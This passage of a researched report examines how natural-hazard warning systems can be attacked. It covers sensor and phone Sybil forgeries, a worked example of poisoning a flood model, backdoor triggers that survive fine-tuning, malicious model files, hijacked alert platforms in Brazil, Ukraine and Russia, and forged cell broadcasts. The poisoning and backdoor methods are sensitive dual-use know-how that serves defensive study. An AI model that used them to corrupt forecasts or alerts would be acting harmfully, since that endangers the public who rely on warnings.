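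(5 × 10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with (10⁻³)⁴ = 10⁻¹².

The trade-off looks worse if there is an attacker, who would have to falsify data from only three stations instead of four. The classifier would reject the false signals only if they looked unlike an earthquake, because it classifies waveforms by their shape and has no information about their source.

Deep learning could eventually replace more of the chain. Zhang and Zhang built neural networks that detect an earthquake, locate it and estimate its magnitude directly from the recordings of up to 12 stations. In tests on past earthquakes in Japan and California, the networks typically did this within about four seconds of the first trigger, with average location errors of 2.6 to 6.3 km. To train them, the team combined 94,586 single-station recordings into 355,001 artificial earthquakes, often mixing recordings of different events.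 This helps the networks work in regions not covered by their training data. But it also trains them to accept combinations of signals that never occurred together, and an attacker forging an earthquake would try to supply such a combination.

Few researchers have tested AI earthquake detectors against deliberate deception. A 2020 conference talk, *Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks*, applied evasion attacks to published detectors. The attacks altered the data that reached the detectors, not the instruments or links of a working network, and the talk's abstract gives no success rates. Even ordinary faults, such as missing channels or unusually noisy input, have received comparatively little attention, according to *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026). Yet faults of that sort, not adversarial changes to the data, caused the only false alarm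 that ShakeAlert has sent for an earthquake that never happened.

### Networks built from phones

In much of the world, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead of seismic stations to detect earthquakes. A phone's accelerometer, which senses when the screen is rotated, can also pick up P-waves. Google combines measurements from many phones to recognise an earthquake, then alerts other phones in the area. Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) reports that the system started in the United States in 2020 and is switched on by default in most Android phones. This system warned people in Venezuela in June 2026, according to Harvard University (2026).

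In the early hours of 14 February 2025, Google's alert system sent two alerts to phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, warning of an earthquake of magnitude up to 5.5 at sea, 55 km from Ubatuba. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that neither Brazilian nor international seismic stations had recorded anything, although an earthquake above magnitude four or five would have been clear in their data.

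Google said its system had detected phone signals near the coast of São Paulo, according to 9to5Google. The company switched off the alerts throughout Brazil while it investigated. Bonggolto, in *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure*, called the incident the first major false alarm since the system's launch and noted that Google had not yet revealed the exact cause. The supposed epicentre was offshore, where there are no phones on the sea floor, so all the measurements came from one side of it, which may have made the error harder to catch.

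Brazil is also a difficult place to run such a system because strong earthquakes are so rare there that even occasional false alarms can outnumber true ones.

A higher detection threshold might have prevented the false alarm in Brazil, but it could also make underestimates like the one during the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey more common. Android's alert system sent 500,000 low-level notices during those earthquakes when it should have sent 10 million of its loudest alerts, according to Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025).

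Phones do not depend on a single communications line like the one in Nevada. A thousand phones with different owners appear to provide independent measurements, and a broken sensor in one of them hardly matters. But a phone network has to accept measurements from devices that join, move and disappear all the time, whereas the operator of a seismic network knows where each station is and who installed it. An attacker might exploit this by simulating phones in software and having them report shaking that never happened. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants to outvote the real ones. A thousand simulated phones under one person's control would count as a single cause in the calculation above.

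The risk remains theoretical. A real vibration that shook many phones at once could have caused the false alarm in Brazil, so that alarm is not evidence of this risk. An attacker would have to get past whatever checks Google applies to the devices and their locations, and outweigh the data from real phones nearby, which would show no shaking. Outweighing that data would be easiest where few people live, so a forgery would be most likely to succeed where it would alarm the fewest people nearby. A high enough false magnitude could still extend the alert to a distant city, as happened in San Francisco with the Nevada alarm.

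## Poisoned training data and compromised models

An evasion attack on a weather model works only while the attacker keeps falsifying observations. Data poisoning changes what the model learns, so tampering once can distort every forecast until the operator retrains the model on clean data. The attacker has to tamper with the data long before a storm or flood and wait for the operator to train a new model, but does not need to do anything during the event itself. An attacker can also corrupt a model without touching its training data, by planting a hidden trigger in a model that others will download, or by altering the model file or the software that runs it.

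*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* points out that false live data also become poisoned training data when an operator stores them and later uses them for retraining. A forged river level could then distort the current forecast and, after retraining, next season's forecast.

### A flood model that learns from falsified gauges

Suppose a town floods when its river reaches 4 metres. The flood service predicts the river level in the town, y, from the level at a gauge several hours upstream, x. The true relationship is y = x + 1, so the town floods when the upstream level reaches 3 metres. The service does not know this and estimates the relationship each season by fitting a straight line to the latest 1,000 pairs of readings. The upstream readings average 1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

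An attacker lowers 30 of the 1,000 town readings, or 3%, by one metre each. He picks times of high water, when the upstream level averaged 2.5 metres. If δ_i is his change to reading i, the slope of the fitted line changes by

Δb = Σ (x_i − x̄) δ_i / Σ (x_i − x̄)² = (30 × 1 × (−1)) / (1,000 × 0.5²) = −0.12.

The average town reading also drops, from 2.50 to 2.47 metres, so the model learns

y = 2.47 + 0.88 (x − 1.5).

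When the upstream gauge shows 3 metres, the model now predicts 3.79 metres in the town and the service issues no warning. If the attacker raises the same readings instead, the error goes the other way:

| Training data | Upstream level at which the model predicts a flood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All readings honest | 3.00 m | correct warnings |
| 3% of town readings 1 m too low | 3.24 m | no warning of floods that peak between 3.00 and 3.24 m |
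| 3% of town readings 1 m too high | 2.81 m | false alarms between 2.81 and 3.00 m |

For larger floods, the lowered readings delay the warning, by almost two and a half hours if the river rises 10 cm an hour. The raised readings cause false alarms. With one forecast a day and normally distributed levels, the number of warnings every two years rises from about one to three, and more than two thirds of them are false.

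Errors of a metre would stand out if genuine readings lay close to the line. The attacker could instead lower 60 high-water readings by half a metre, which would shift the line just as much. The service might also notice that the slope had fallen from 1.00 to 0.88 since last season, but real changes to the river, such as dredging, can also alter the slope and are one reason to retrain. Training on more seasons offers better protection. With ten seasons of data, or 10,000 pairs, the same 30 false readings would raise the predicted flood level by only 2 cm.

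Experiments on real data confirm that poisoning a few percent of the training records can be enough to distort a model. Early research concentrated on models that sort things into categories. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) then systematically studied attacks on linear regression, the method in the flood example, using data on health care, loans and house prices. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) added 2% false records to the training data of a medical model and raised its mean squared error to 150%. That figure measures overall error, but an attacker who only wants to move a warning threshold can concentrate on the records near it.

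### Is poisoning impractical?

In a white paper written at the IT company Eviden for ECMWF, Mahendran and colleagues call poisoning "quite impractical" for weather forecasting. They point out that an attacker needs access to the training data, that the good documentation of archives such as ERA5 would expose changes, and that poisoning affects only future models.

This argument is convincing for today's global models. ERA5 contains more than 750,000 hourly estimates of the atmosphere, starting in 1940, so falsifying a week of them would alter about 0.02% of the total. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that most AI weather models learn from ERA5. Many developers must therefore have copies, and comparing them would expose a later change. However, the delay before an attack takes effect may shrink. The same paper points out that a model with fixed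 weights can fit current data less and less well over the years, which gives operators a reason to retrain. Its method avoids retraining by adjusting the starting data instead of the model.

Documentation protects an archive against later changes, but not against readings that were false when they arrived, because every copy then contains the same error. In ERA5, data assimilation weighs each new reading against many others, but a river gauge may be the only instrument for many kilometres, with no nearby readings to compare against.

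Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning might matter for systems that are continuously retrained. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about machine learning in general. Local warning systems can be retrained this way, and some are also easy for attackers to reach. Alsalem (2026), in *Securing AI-Driven Systems for Environmental Sustainability in IoT Applications*, describes battery-powered field sensors that send temperatures by LoRa, a low-power radio technique, to a server that later trains a model for low-temperature alerts. If the operator has built a custom link without authentication, anyone within radio range can submit readings. An attacker could send falsely high temperatures so that the model learns to miss cold snaps. Correctly configured LoRaWAN networks, which add a security layer to the same radio technique, prevent this by checking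 the origin of each message.

An attacker may not have to break into a crowd-sourced network, since he can sign up as a contributor. *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* lists poisoning among the risks for networks that train models on the data they receive.

Removing suspicious values before training can make forecasts less accurate. In Alsalem's simulations with public environmental data, such a filter raised the error of a fine-dust forecast by up to about 104% because it discarded real extremes along with the false readings. Flood models have the same problem, since they learn to recognize floods from the rare high readings that a filter would flag.

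Landslide and wildfire models also learn from rare events. According to *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024), smoke is so rare that developers of camera-based smoke detectors have little training data. Each false example therefore influences the model more than it would in a large dataset. A system trained on photographs sent in by the public would be particularly exposed to poisoning.

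Training a model on data from many places reduces the effect of an attack on any one of them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) describes a river model trained on 1,347 German catchments together, so a single gauge supplied less than 0.1% of its data on average. But the model also learns 16 numbers for each catchment to capture its individual behaviour, and an attacker who falsified one gauge might distort those. The same paper reports that government flood services still make little use of deep learning, which limits the present risk. Simple models can be poisoned too, however, as the straight line in the flood example shows.

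Models that predict the weather directly from observations fall between ERA5 and the river gauge in how easily an attacker could poison their training data. Mahendran and colleagues discuss these models only in connection with explaining forecasts. If a centre trains such a model once on a fixed archive, the attacker still has to wait for the next version, and the volume of data dilutes the changes. However, false observations would enter training without assimilation first weighing them against other observations. Frequent retraining on recent observations would also remove the delay.

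### Hidden triggers

A flood service could discover the shifted threshold in the example by checking its forecasts against untampered readings. A backdoor is harder to find because the model forecasts normally until a pattern called the trigger appears in its input. An attacker might add a small, distinctive fluctuation to some upstream readings in the training data and pair those readings with low river levels in the town. The trained model would then predict a low level whenever it received that fluctuation, however high the river was.

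*BACKTIME* (2024) introduced this attack for forecasts of several linked quantities. The attacker has to choose the trigger before he knows what a model will learn from it, which creates one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise L( f_θ*(x + g), y_target ) over g,

where θ* = the weights that minimise L( f_θ(x), y ) over the clean and poisoned records together.

Here g is the trigger, y_target is the false forecast the attacker wants, and L is the prediction error. The attacker alternates between training a stand-in model and improving the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes that the attacker can alter the training data but does not know the design of the model that will be trained on it. It names traffic, electricity consumption and finance as applications. *BadTime* (2025) extends backdoors to long-term forecasts. These attacks would all need to be adapted to a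 hazard model.

To use a backdoor, the attacker has to come back and insert the trigger into live data, so he loses one of the main advantages of poisoning. But he can choose when the false forecast appears, and he doesn't have to calculate a new perturbation for that day's weather.

An attacker can also build the trigger into a pre-trained model and publish it. Anyone who fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further for a new region or task, may unknowingly inherit the trigger. Fine-tuning can erase a trigger, but researchers have found ways to make triggers survive it. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) ties the trigger to weights that fine-tuning is unlikely to change much. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a trigger in a pre-trained image model becomes active only after fine-tuning, so testing the model beforehand would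 not reveal it. This could affect smoke detectors if their developers start from a general image model.

Users of a published model often cannot check how it was trained, because providers tend to release the weights but not the training data, as *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) notes. This is less of a problem in weather forecasting, where much of the training data is public and a suspicious user could in principle retrain the model and compare the results.

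Strange behaviour is poor evidence of a backdoor, because untampered models behave strangely too. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran physics checks on a flood-forecasting model with public weights, and the model failed 6 of the 11 that applied to it. In one failed check, adding 120 mm of rain lowered the runoff the model predicted afterwards by 0.18 mm a day.

### Altered files and software

Some model files can run code when a computer opens them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that attackers have uploaded malicious files of this type to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and that the site's scanner cannot catch them all because its lists of suspicious patterns are incomplete. The cases the paper mentions were used for phishing, not for attacks on forecasts. However, such a file could give an attacker control of a forecasting computer, allowing them to alter forecasts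 without poisoning any training data. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a safer way to load these files.

An attacker could also change the model's weights and leave the file otherwise harmless. Users can compare a file's digital fingerprint with the original's to detect a swap made after publication, but this check can't detect tampering before the model's release.

Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on a model's weights less of a risk in weather forecasting than in other fields, and do not see the supply chain as a current problem there. That is reasonable for ECMWF, which trains its own models. A small weather service that downloads a model from a third party has less control over it, and even a large centre relies on software libraries written elsewhere. An altered library could falsify a model's output even if no one had tampered with the model or its data.

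### Attacks on flood, landslide and wildfire models

There appears to be no published poisoning attack on a flood, landslide or wildfire model. The few published attack tests alter the data that a trained model receives, and none shows a false public warning.

The most detailed is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models*. The team compared the learned model of 1,347 German catchments with HBV, a widely used model that represents snow, soil and groundwater as a series of water stores. Both calculate river flow from daily rain, temperature and potential evaporation. The team altered these inputs with the fast gradient sign method:

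X_ε = X + ε · sign(∇_X J)

The attack changes every input value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases J, the error of the flow forecast. Most of the tests used an ε of 0.2, which means 0.2 mm a day for rain and evaporation and 0.2 °C for temperature. These changes are well below the usual errors in such data.

Under attack, the learned model's median Kling–Gupta efficiency, a measure of accuracy on which a perfect forecast scores 1, fell from 0.833 to 0.728, and HBV's fell from 0.681 to 0.517. The learned model was therefore more accurate under attack than HBV was without one. In one catchment of 136 square kilometres, HBV's predicted flow changed on some days by more than 1 mm, equivalent to about 1.6 cubic metres a second. Errors grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change made by the attack, and predictions seldom collapsed, though the effect tended to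 be greater in dry catchments.

HBV represents physical processes but still did worse, so doing so does not automatically make a model safer. HBV is far simpler than a physics-based weather model, and the team used a version whose gradient was easy to compute.

These results provide little evidence about false flood alarms. The attack increased the average error over a ten-year test period, but it was not designed to push a particular forecast across a warning threshold. It also used the flows that gauges later measured, which a real attacker would not know in advance. The team left backdoors and the effect on flood warnings to later work.

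Other studies are less closely related to flood warning. *Identifying Trustworthiness Challenges in Deep Learning Models for Continental-Scale Water Quality Prediction* (2025) found that similar machine-learning models of river water quality were sensitive to outliers, random noise and deliberate changes, especially when predicting nutrients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation* (2025) is about models that map water in satellite radar images. These models can show the extent of a flood but do not predict one.

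*Evaluating Robustness of Landslide Susceptibility Mapping Models Using ZOO Attack* (2026) claims to be the first study of its kind for landslides. ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates a model's gradient by changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. The team measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen landslide site as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stable one. Without an attack, a random forest scored 0.937 and XGBoost scored 0.900. The attack reduced these scores by 8.31% and 0.97%, leaving the random forest less accurate than XGBoost. Both models show where slopes are prone to slide, not when, so an attacker could use this method to distort a hazard map but not to trigger an immediate alarm.

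The wildfire study tested smoke detectors by adding random noise to whole camera images and by pasting small pictures into them. It also proposed four ways of varying the training images to make the detectors more reliable. Random noise is a weaker test than a perturbation designed for a particular model, but an attacker with access to the camera's video feed could insert something like the pasted pictures. Forged satellite fire data, as in *Firefly*, would affect a much larger area than tampering with a single camera's feed.

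## Breaking into the systems that send alerts

In the alert hijackings known so far, attackers broke into an alert platform, an app's control panel or a broadcaster's equipment and sent their own messages. None of them tampered with measurements or a model, so a more robust AI model would not have stopped them.

### Ten false alerts in Brazil

Brazil's national alert system, Defesa Civil Alerta, uses cell broadcast, which lets mobile networks send one message to every phone in an area. JC's *Defesa Civil Alerta já emitiu mais de 4 mil avisos desde 2024* (2026) reports that the system grew from a pilot in 11 municipalities in August 2024 to cover the whole country in October 2025. Diario de Pernambuco's *Sistema de notificação de desastre evoluiu, mas ainda tem fragilidades* (2026) explains that an alert normally begins with a forecast, which a trained official enters on a platform that passes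 it on to the phones. Estado de Minas' *Defesa Civil Alerta* (2026) describes how this works in the control room of the state of Minas Gerais, where a meteorologist monitors the clouds and reports to the lieutenant in charge, and a sergeant fills in a form to send the alert. The intruders of June 2026 skipped the earlier steps and went directly to the form.

They marked every message "extreme", a level officials reserve for grave and immediate danger. Alerts at this level make a phone sound an alarm even in silent mode, and users cannot switch them off.

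Wolnei Wolff, the national civil defence secretary, counted ten alerts, nine sent by cell broadcast and one by the older text message system, according to Agência Brasil's *Defesa Civil* (2026). Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026) gives the times from a government document for the federal police. Someone used the account of a civil defence agent from Pará, a state in the Amazon, to send an alert to Rio de Janeiro at 23:41 on Friday 19 June and another to Curitiba at 23:45. The remaining alerts came from a second Pará agent's account between 1:20 and 1:23 on Saturday morning. The platform went offline at 1:30, according to Defesa Civil's *Nota oficial* (2026).

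Wolff told reporters that his technicians had blocked the first account and that the intruders had immediately switched to another, which they had cloned or created from outside, according to Exame's *Paraná foi o epicentro de ataque hacker com falsos alertas* (2026). He placed the first alert in Curitiba, whereas the document places it in Rio de Janeiro and attributes both accounts to existing agents. The document is probably more reliable on the order of the alerts, since it gives a time for each and Wolff was speaking only hours after the attack. If the intruders did switch accounts immediately after the block, the first account remained usable for most of the 95 minutes between the two waves.

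The block came too late to stop the first two alerts and didn't stop the other eight. Shutting down the whole platform after the first wave would have stopped those eight, but it would also have left the country without its main way of reaching phones in a real disaster. An operator who sees one strange alert at midnight can't tell whether the intruder has one account or several. If the intruder has only one, a shutdown removes the main warning channel when blocking that account would have been enough.

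Both agents had permission to send alerts only within the state of Pará, yet the messages reached places as far as thousands of kilometres away, so stolen passwords alone do not explain what happened. The document reports signs that the user could operate the platform without this territorial limit. Either the software had a flaw or somebody had set the permissions wrongly. If the limit had worked, the two accounts could have alarmed only one state.

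The false alerts were easy to recognize from their text. Most contained the word "misantropi4", a misspelling of the Portuguese for misanthropy, and people in Belo Horizonte received an announcement that aliens had arrived. But the platform also records the type of danger for each alert, and the intruders had registered theirs as floods, tornadoes and landslides. Correio Braziliense's *Documentos indicam que alertas falsos foram emitidos com credenciais do Pará* (2026) reports that users in Paraná then saw an extreme landslide warning on Google Maps, which had received the platform's data. This warning was easier to believe than the original messages because it looked ordinary and appeared on a map that many people trust.

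Nobody has established how many phones sounded. BSS's *Brazil probes possible cyberattack on alert system* (2026), an AFP report, refers to millions of people. The figure of 30 million in some headlines is, according to the text of Diario de Pernambuco's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil atingiu ao menos 30 milhões* (2026), the combined population of eight cities where people received alerts. It is too high for those cities, because small children have no phones and the system reaches only models released since 2020 that have 4G or 5G coverage, but it leaves out the smaller towns that were also affected. The ministry responsible said it could not give a number because the alerts had not followed the system's normal pattern.

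The attack involved only ten messages, but its nine false cell broadcasts, all sent in a single night, make up more than 4% of the system's extreme alerts. By 25 November 2026 the system had issued just over 4,000 warnings in more than two years, of which the minister classed 5%, or about 200, as extreme.

How the intruders obtained the accounts is still unknown. The ministry said in June that it had not confirmed any theory about the culprit or the method, according to Correio Braziliense's *Após ataque, Defesa Civil restringe sistema de alerta aos estados* (2026). Gabriel (2026) wrote in *Defesa Civil aumenta segurança contra hackers e quer novo sistema* that the police were examining whether the passwords had leaked in hidden parts of the internet. A specialist in digital law told Correio Braziliense that the attack was basically social engineering, meaning that someone was tricked into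 giving up access. That is possible, but the use of an agent's account does not show whether its owner was tricked, chose a weak password or had nothing to do with the leak.

The route the messages took was disputed at first. Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, said that as far as it knew, the alerts had not passed through the official channels of the technical platform run by an industry association. But Diário do Nordeste's *PF inicia investigação para apurar alertas falsos* quotes Anatel as saying that cell broadcast alerts originate only in the civil defence platform and that phone companies just transmit them. The list of accounts and times in the government document fits the second statement better.

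The government suspended the accounts involved and blocked all outside access. When the system resumed on Sunday, the states had to ask a national centre in Brasília to send their warnings. This kept intruders out but added a step to every genuine warning. By 11 November, the sergeant in Minas Gerais was sending alerts himself again.

### Air raid apps in Ukraine and Russia

Some Ukrainians rely on an app called Air Alert to decide whether to take shelter from Russian missiles and drones. The companies Ajax Systems and Stfalcon developed it with support from the Ministry of Digital Transformation. At 22:47 on Sunday 1 November 2026, it began to send false warnings of radiation, chemical attacks, a nuclear strike and street fighting in Kyiv, according to CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked*. One message, in Russian, told people not to worry because the Oreshnik,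 a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads, was on its way. At 23:02, the Air Force announced on several platforms that there was no radiation threat.

The developers explained on 3 November that the intruders had entered the operator's interface, where civil defence staff report threats, and not the app on people's phones. UA.News' *Cyberattack on the "Air Raid Alert" App* reports that they got in through the workstation of the operator on duty. The intruders also sent out a link to an outside Telegram channel. The developers shut down the interface and the servers behind the app, and restored the main functions within two hours. During that time the attack had, in effect, also switched off a source of genuine warnings in a country at war, although sirens and official Telegram channels were still available.

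It is less clear whether the false alarm went beyond phones. According to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's air raid alert system hacked, Air Force says*, reporters in several parts of the country heard sirens in the streets. The emergency service and the Kyiv city administration said that the national warning system and the sirens were working normally. NV's *Разработчики приложения Повітряна тривога объяснили, как злоумышленники рассылали фейковые оповещения* reports that the interface also passes messages to street sirens and loudspeakers connected to it, so a siren could work as intended and still sound for a false threat. But some sirens may also have sounded for a real threat, and no official account establishes whether the false alarm set off any of them.

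The best-known account of how the intruders got in comes only from a group calling itself Hitcore, which claimed responsibility through Mash, a Russian Telegram channel. The group said it had tricked an employee into giving it access to his computer. *Хотел откровенные фотографии, а получил вредоносную программу*, a report in the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda, repeats the group's version, in which the man met someone online through a fake account and opened a malicious file. The developers said the intruders got in through a workstation, which is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. According to Okezone News' *Aplikasi Peringatan Serangan Udara Ukraina Diretas, Mendadak Kirimkan Notifikasi Bahaya Nuklir* (2026), nobody had previously linked Hitcore to any known attack.

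At 2:45 Moscow time, about three hours after the first false warnings in Ukraine, the app of Russia's emergencies ministry sent people in 33 regions a false warning that nuclear warheads had been launched, with advice to stock up on food for three weeks and shelter in basements. The ministry said an attacker had used a vulnerability to reach the app's administration panel, according to Moskva 24's *В МЧС установили уязвимость в приложении, из-за которой стал возможен его взлом*. False messages also appeared in official channels on Max, a Russian messaging service, so anyone who checked the app against one of those channels would have found the same false threat.

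The ministry said the attack had not affected Russia's main warning system of sirens, text messages and broadcasts, according to Vedomosti's *Приложение МЧС подверглось кибератаке в 33 регионах* (2026). The ministry is the only source for both that claim and the number of regions.

Inc. Russia found no information that connected the two attacks or pointed to a common culprit, although the timing looks like retaliation. Three hours is a short time to find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar system, so if the second attack was a response to the first, the attackers had probably already found the flaw and held it in reserve.

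### Broadcasters and a silenced service in the United States

American radio and television stations take part in the Emergency Alert System, which lets the authorities interrupt programmes. Each station has a device that receives alerts and puts them on air automatically. On 11 February 2013 viewers of KRTV, a station in Great Falls, Montana, heard an alert that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living. Stations in Michigan and New Mexico broadcast similar alerts. Intruders had reached the devices over the internet, and the stations had never changed the factory passwords.

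The automation that makes the system fast also helps false alerts spread. Many stations monitor others and relay the alerts they receive, so that an alert gets through even if the central link fails. In October 2014 a syndicated radio show played a recording of the tones from an earlier national test as a joke, and equipment in several states treated them as a real alert and passed them on. This happened without a break-in because the tones contain coded instructions and the devices of that period did not check where they came from.

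In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, warned of a series of attacks on radio stations, with recent cases in Texas and Virginia. The attackers had taken over poorly protected equipment that carries sound from the studio to the transmitter, and replaced the programme with alert tones and obscene language. They did not have to break into the alert device, but listeners still heard the familiar signal on a familiar frequency, and the effect on them was the same as in 2013. The FCC's advice had hardly changed since then, and still included replacing default passwords and putting equipment behind a firewall.

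The attack on CodeRED that month disrupted real alerts rather than sending false ones. Cities and counties across the United States used this commercial service to phone and text residents who had signed up for local warnings. Criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that locks data until the owner pays. Its operator, Crisis24, abandoned the old platform and rebuilt the service from a March 2025 backup, so people who had signed up since then were missing. In the meantime, local authorities had to use other channels, such as the federal alert system and social media.

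The criminals wanted money and sent no false warning. But a resident who relied on CodeRED might have received no warning of a flood during the outage, even if the forecast was perfect. The attack also shows how a single supplier can be a weak point for many otherwise unconnected communities.

### Why a phone accepts a forged alert

All the intruders described so far took over equipment or accounts belonging to the warning system. An attacker can also imitate a mobile network and send a forged cell broadcast directly to nearby phones.

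Before a call, the phone and the network prove their identities to each other with a shared secret key. Cell broadcast has no such step because it must reach every phone in the area at once, including those of foreign visitors and those without a valid contract, without overloading the network with millions of replies. A phone therefore reads any warning sent by the station it is listening to. The message contains a category, an identification number and a text, but nothing that proves who sent it, so the phone sounds the alarm if the format is correct.

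A team at the University of Colorado Boulder showed in *This is Your President Speaking* (2019) that this weakness is practical to exploit. The researchers used a commercially available programmable radio and software that anyone can download to forge presidential alerts, the American category that users could not block. They sent the forged alerts only to phones they had shielded from the outside world. In a simulated attack on a football stadium, four portable transmitters reached 49,300 of the 50,000 seats with a success rate of 90%.

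The stadium favours the attacker because it packs tens of thousands of people into a small space, where a few weak transmitters are enough and a crowd might rush for the exits. In an ordinary town the same equipment would reach far fewer people, and phones with a strong signal from a real station might not receive messages from the false one. The simulation counted the phones that would receive the message and did not estimate how many people would believe it.

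The problem persists in the newer 5G standard. Evangelos Bitsikas and Christina Pöpper demonstrated in *You Have Been Warned* (2022) that an attacker could forge 5G warnings and suppress genuine ones. Suppression works because a phone listens to one station at a time. If it is listening to a false station that sends no alerts, it misses the alert from the real network. The owner notices nothing, because a phone also shows no alert when there is no danger.

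Forged broadcasts also leave less evidence than alerts sent through a hijacked platform. In Brazil, investigators could list the accounts used and the minute each alert went out because the platform had recorded them. A forged alert never passes through the agency or the phone company, so neither has a record of it. They may find out only when people call to ask about it.

Fraudsters in several countries have already driven through cities with false base stations, sending text messages that lure people to fake bank websites. These messages differ in type from emergency alerts, but the fraudsters have solved the practical problem of getting phones to receive messages from a false station. None of the alert hijackings in Brazil, Ukraine, Russia or the United States used false base stations, perhaps because an account or a badly protected device gave the attackers a much larger audience for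 less effort.

### A stolen account or a corrupted forecast

An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm can therefore choose between routes that differ in what they require and in how long the deception lasts:

| | Stolen account or control panel | Forged cell broadcast | Corrupted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | access to an operator's account, computer or device | radio equipment close to the victims | many coordinated false values and a model to compute them |
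| Area reached | up to a whole country | the surroundings of the transmitters | wherever the false weather appears |
| Who sends the warning | the attacker | the attacker | the agency itself |
| Evidence | real attacks | laboratory tests and a simulation | experiments with past weather data |

Using a stolen account is by far the easiest of these methods, if the attacker can get one. The second wave in Brazil took three minutes and required no knowledge of the weather. Corrupting a weather centre's forecast would take far more preparation, and no one has shown that it can be done outside an experiment.

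An agency can deny a false warning sent from its stolen account because it knows it did not send it. The Ukrainian Air Force took 15 minutes to do so. In Brazil, the civil defence agencies of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Paraná also issued denials soon after the attack, but these may not have reached the people the alarm had woken. A lawyer in Rio de Janeiro who sued the national agency complained that there had been no official notice that the alert was false, according to Jovem Pan's *Advogado processa Defesa Civil após ser acordado por falso alerta*. A statement on a website does not make a silenced phone ring, and the platform that could have sent a correction to phones was offline.

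If a corrupted forecast survived all the checks, the forecasters would believe it, and the agency would issue the warning in its own words and through all its channels. Some people in Kyiv recognised the false alerts because they checked Telegram and found no matching alert. After a corrupted forecast, however, a second official source would confirm the warning because both would draw on the same prediction. The agency could not deny the warning until later forecasts or the weather showed that something was wrong.

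The value of this advantage depends on the hazard. A family that learns of a hurricane two days ahead has time to hear a denial before leaving home, so a hijacked evacuation alert would achieve little if the agency denied it within an hour. People have to act at once for an earthquake, a missile or a tsunami that starts near the coast, and a denial after 15 minutes comes too late to change their first response. A stolen account is therefore best suited to faking sudden dangers, while a corrupted forecast is best suited to faking dangers that develop over days.

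The hijackers in Brazil made it easier than necessary for the agency to refute them. Alerts about alien invasions or zombies are obviously false, but the false missile alert that a state employee sent by mistake in Hawaii in 2018 looked genuine and came from the right office. A plausible flood warning during heavy rain would be harder to refute than "misantropi4". In a country where officials in many states can send alerts, staff in the capital might at first assume that a colleague elsewhere had issued the warning. The intruder would then benefit from some of the real forecast's credibility without having to change the forecast. The deception would not last long, because someone would eventually check with the official whose account the intruder had used.

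An attacker who wants to conceal a real disaster has even more reason to target the forecast instead of the alert system. An attack like the one on CodeRED silences one service, and the authorities can still warn people in other ways if they know a storm is coming. If the attacker removes the storm from the forecast, the authorities won't know to send a warning, even if every channel is working. Such an attack on the forecast would work best before the storm has formed.

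The record of real attacks is consistent with alerts being easier to hijack than forecasts are to corrupt, but it exaggerates the difference. Alerts are designed to be noticed, so millions of people notice a hijacked one within seconds. If someone had slightly corrupted a forecast, it would probably have looked like one of the many forecasts that are wrong anyway, and nobody might have looked for an intruder.

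## What false and missed warnings do to people

Most of what researchers know about the harm from false warnings comes from accidents and ordinary forecast errors. A state employee's mistake caused the 2018 missile alert in Hawaii, and technical faults caused most of the false readings behind the Nevada earthquake alert. The 2026 hijackings frightened people and temporarily put two alert services out of action, but no death or injury from them appears to be on record. Accidents are still a good guide to how people would first react to an attack, because people respond to the message and cannot see what caused it. They are less useful for predicting later effects, because an attacker can choose when to send a false warning and can send more.

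### The first minutes

Just after 8 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an alert that a ballistic missile was incoming, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, explain that an employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack and sent the alert by phone, television and radio. The agency issued its first denial on social media 13 minutes later, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. A missile from North Korea would have arrived after about 20 minutes, so many people probably began to doubt the alert before anyone told them it was false.

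Murthy and colleagues, who worked at the US public health agency, analysed 14,530 original Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before and the 38 minutes after the correction. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. The fear continued after the correction, when posts rose from about 155 a minute to 228 and new themes appeared, including anger at the agency that sent the alert, doubts about future alerts and complaints from people who had not known where to shelter. The search terms would also have picked up posts from outside Hawaii, so the increase may partly reflect the news spreading.

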